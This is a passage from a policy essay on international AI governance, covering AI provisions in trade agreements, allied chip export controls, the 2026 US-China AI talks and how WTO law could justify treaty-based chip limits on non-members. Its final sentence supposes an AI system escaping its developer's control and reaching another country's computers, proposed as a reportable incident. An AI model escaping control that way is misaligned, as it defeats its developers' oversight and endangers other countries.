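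The binding clauses are mostly on older subjects. All the promises on customs duties are binding, and so are most of those on intellectual property. Soft language is more common in clauses on data flows and on newer subjects such as interoperability and mutual recognition, which are closer to what AI safety would need.

Sisto and van der Marel then tested whether the clauses increase trade. They measured how many European firms in each sector used at least one AI technology in 2021, and examined whether trade between two countries grew more in the AI-intensive sectors as their agreements acquired more of these provisions. Binding provisions were associated with about 13 per cent more trade in those sectors, and non-binding ones with about 12 per cent more. They think the non-binding provisions work because regulators who cooperate remove obstacles that are hard to define in a treaty.

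This is encouraging for governments that can agree only to talk. But countries willing to sign soft clauses may already have been aligning their rules, and the study's controls for the trend between each pair of countries only partly account for this. The survey of AI use also predates ChatGPT. The main limit is that the study measured trade, so it doesn't show whether promising to cooperate on standards makes any AI system safer.

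### Security cooperation among allies

Allied export controls mainly close gaps in US controls. If only the United States refused to sell advanced chipmaking machines to China, Chinese firms could buy them from ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market. The United States therefore pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting the most advanced machines, despite ASML's opposition.

Shared threat assessments let governments act together on evidence that none of them would show a trade panel. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, cite the close cooperation between the United States and the EU on export controls and sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The threat was obvious to both. Calcara and Meyers find three barriers to similar cooperation on AI: American policy is unpredictable, European countries disagree about China,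 and the United States gives too little weight to its allies' interests.

American policy on chip sales to China has been unpredictable. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. A few months later it allowed them again, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 for a 25 per cent fee. Calcara and Meyers describe export controls as pulled between denying technology to rivals, keeping an industrial lead and striking deals. Allies that give up their own firms' sales for security have reason to resent the United States for selling exemptions.

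The Biden administration had also strained relations with its allies. Its "AI diffusion rule" sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips, and put Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states under stricter licensing than other EU members. European leaders feared that it would divide the EU's single market. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025, but its June 2026 order cut off all foreign users from two Anthropic models. By April 2026, Sweden and Greece were the only EU members to have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain.

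One ally's security measure can also hurt another. When the United States issued its rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms in September 2025, China responded by restricting rare-earth exports worldwide, which hit European manufacturers too. Calcara and Meyers recommend that Washington and Brussels jointly assess AI risks and plan for retaliation. They consider a grand strategic agreement unfeasible for now and suggest starting with older types of chip, where the two sides' interests are closer.

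### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, began talking about its dangers in 2026, mainly through security and trade officials. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials supported the talks as a way for Washington to gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This security argument for cooperation may persuade people whom an appeal to shared safety would not.

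The first dialogue on AI between China and the United States took place in September, within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. Meanwhile, President Trump was publicly rejecting international rules, posting "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" before that month's summit in Washington (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

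*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the US and China ended their summit without a formal AI agreement, but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the results as short of a major breakthrough. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the governments were expected to share methods for testing models and create a direct line for serious incidents before the November meeting in Shenzhen.

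Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips earlier the same week, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

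The talks weaken the claim that a security framing prevents cooperation between rivals, because the two governments kept negotiating while one of them restricted chips on security grounds. But the governments have agreed only to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of weapons. Neither has agreed to accept the other's safety tests or to limit the models its companies may build.

### Trade limits on countries outside an agreement

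Several proposals for an AI treaty would go much further and restrict trade with countries that stay out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Members would by default refuse requests to sell AI chips to non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would restrict outsiders' access to the most advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which members would share a list of controlled countries and an international authority would in effect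 license exports to them.

Trade limits on countries outside an AI safety treaty are meant to keep them from doing what members have given up, and to give them a reason to join. These limits need a justification under WTO law because a treaty binds only the countries that sign it. If 60 countries, including the United States and China, stopped selling advanced chips to India because it had not signed, India would still have its WTO rights to equal treatment and to trade free of export bans. Iran and North Korea would have no such claim because they are not WTO members.

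Members could defend the limits under the public-policy exception for life and health. They could cite as a precedent the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It banned imports of these chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to non-members starting in 1993, but exempted any non-member that the members found to be complying with its limits. A lawyer from the GATT secretariat advised during the negotiations that the public-policy exceptions could cover such a scheme. No government ever challenged it, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

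An AI treaty could copy the exemption. India, for example, could then buy chips without signing if it accepted the same training limits and data centre inspections as members. A panel would consider the safety of India's data centres rather than its treaty membership, which would help a great deal with the opening condition. The members would also need to have negotiated seriously with India first, as the United States learned in the turtle case.

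The comparison with ozone is weaker on incentives. Members of the Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, and industry had substitutes to sell them. A country without advanced chips has no harmless substitute for them, so it may prefer to build its own. Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Calling the chip limits a safety measure would not by itself persuade these countries to accept them.

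The security exception fits poorly, because declining to sign a treaty is neither an emergency nor a military purchase. Invoking the exception would also require the members to treat India as a threat while trying to recruit it.

The security exception's separate paragraph on United Nations obligations, which requires no emergency, is more promising. An AI treaty would not create an obligation under the UN Charter, but a binding Security Council resolution would, as the resolution imposing a trade embargo on Iraq did in 1990. A resolution would bind India too, and Charter obligations prevail over other treaties. The paragraph omits the words "which it considers", so a panel could probably check that the obligation existed, but a clear resolution would make that easy to prove.

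Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto the resolution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Council in September that governments start with a measure every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A resolution that narrow might pass, but it would not justify refusing chips to everyone outside a much broader treaty.

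Members could also ask the WTO for a waiver, which suspends an obligation for a limited time in exceptional circumstances. In 2003 they granted one for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies off the market. It let participants ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, and the WTO has renewed it several times. Governments with a waiver don't have to justify the measures it covers to a dispute panel. But a single member, such as India, could block a waiver for AI safety, because WTO members normally act by consensus even where a three-quarters vote would be enough.

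The treaty's members would do best to include, from the start, the exemption for non-members that comply, because it strengthens the public-policy defence and makes a waiver easier to request. A Security Council resolution would be stronger than either the defence or a waiver, but it would need the same agreement among the great powers as the treaty does.

### What security officials have built

Critics of the public-policy framing can point out that governments have mostly controlled dangerous technology through security channels, and that health and trade ministries have no comparable record. CoCom, a committee of Western allies, coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for refusing chips to outsiders. Later groups coordinated export controls on nuclear equipment, on chemicals and pathogens, and on arms and dual-use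 goods.

That record is impressive, but it was achieved among allies who agreed about the threat, and even then some members cheated for profit. In 1987 it emerged that a subsidiary of Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from a Norwegian arms company. CoCom also depended on having a common enemy, and its members dissolved it soon after the Soviet Union collapsed.

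The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls includes Russia but not China, and decides by consensus. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its partners have adopted some controls on chips and quantum computers outside the arrangement instead of waiting for Russian approval. Controls adopted this way are a poor model for limits on AI training, which would be of little use without China's participation.

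Exclusion has also pushed some countries to develop the technology themselves. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. India continued its nuclear program, tested weapons in 1998, and obtained an exemption from the group in 2008.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did better at including rivals. The United States and Russia both belong, and international inspectors visit civilian chemical plants in every member country under the same rules. Since 2000 the convention has barred members from trading certain dual-use chemicals with non-members. Israel and Egypt belong to the WTO but not to the convention, and neither has challenged the ban there. Security officials and diplomats negotiated the treaty, but it works much like product regulation, with published lists of chemicals and equal treatment of members.

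The critics are therefore right about who is likely to negotiate limits on AI, but that doesn't determine which trade-law exception a government should plead. Arms-control officials could write a treaty with neutral limits and inspections, and trade lawyers could defend it as a measure to protect life.

The closest precedent for an AI alert channel is the convention on early notification that governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted only five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. It requires a government to report a reactor accident that could spread radiation to another country, but not an accident with nuclear weapons. The American proposal of September 2026 covered incidents related to national security, a category that either government could interpret narrowly when a failure embarrassed it. A duty to report any AI system that escapes its developer's control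 and reaches computers in the other country would be harder to evade, and both governments could accept it without calling each other a threat.
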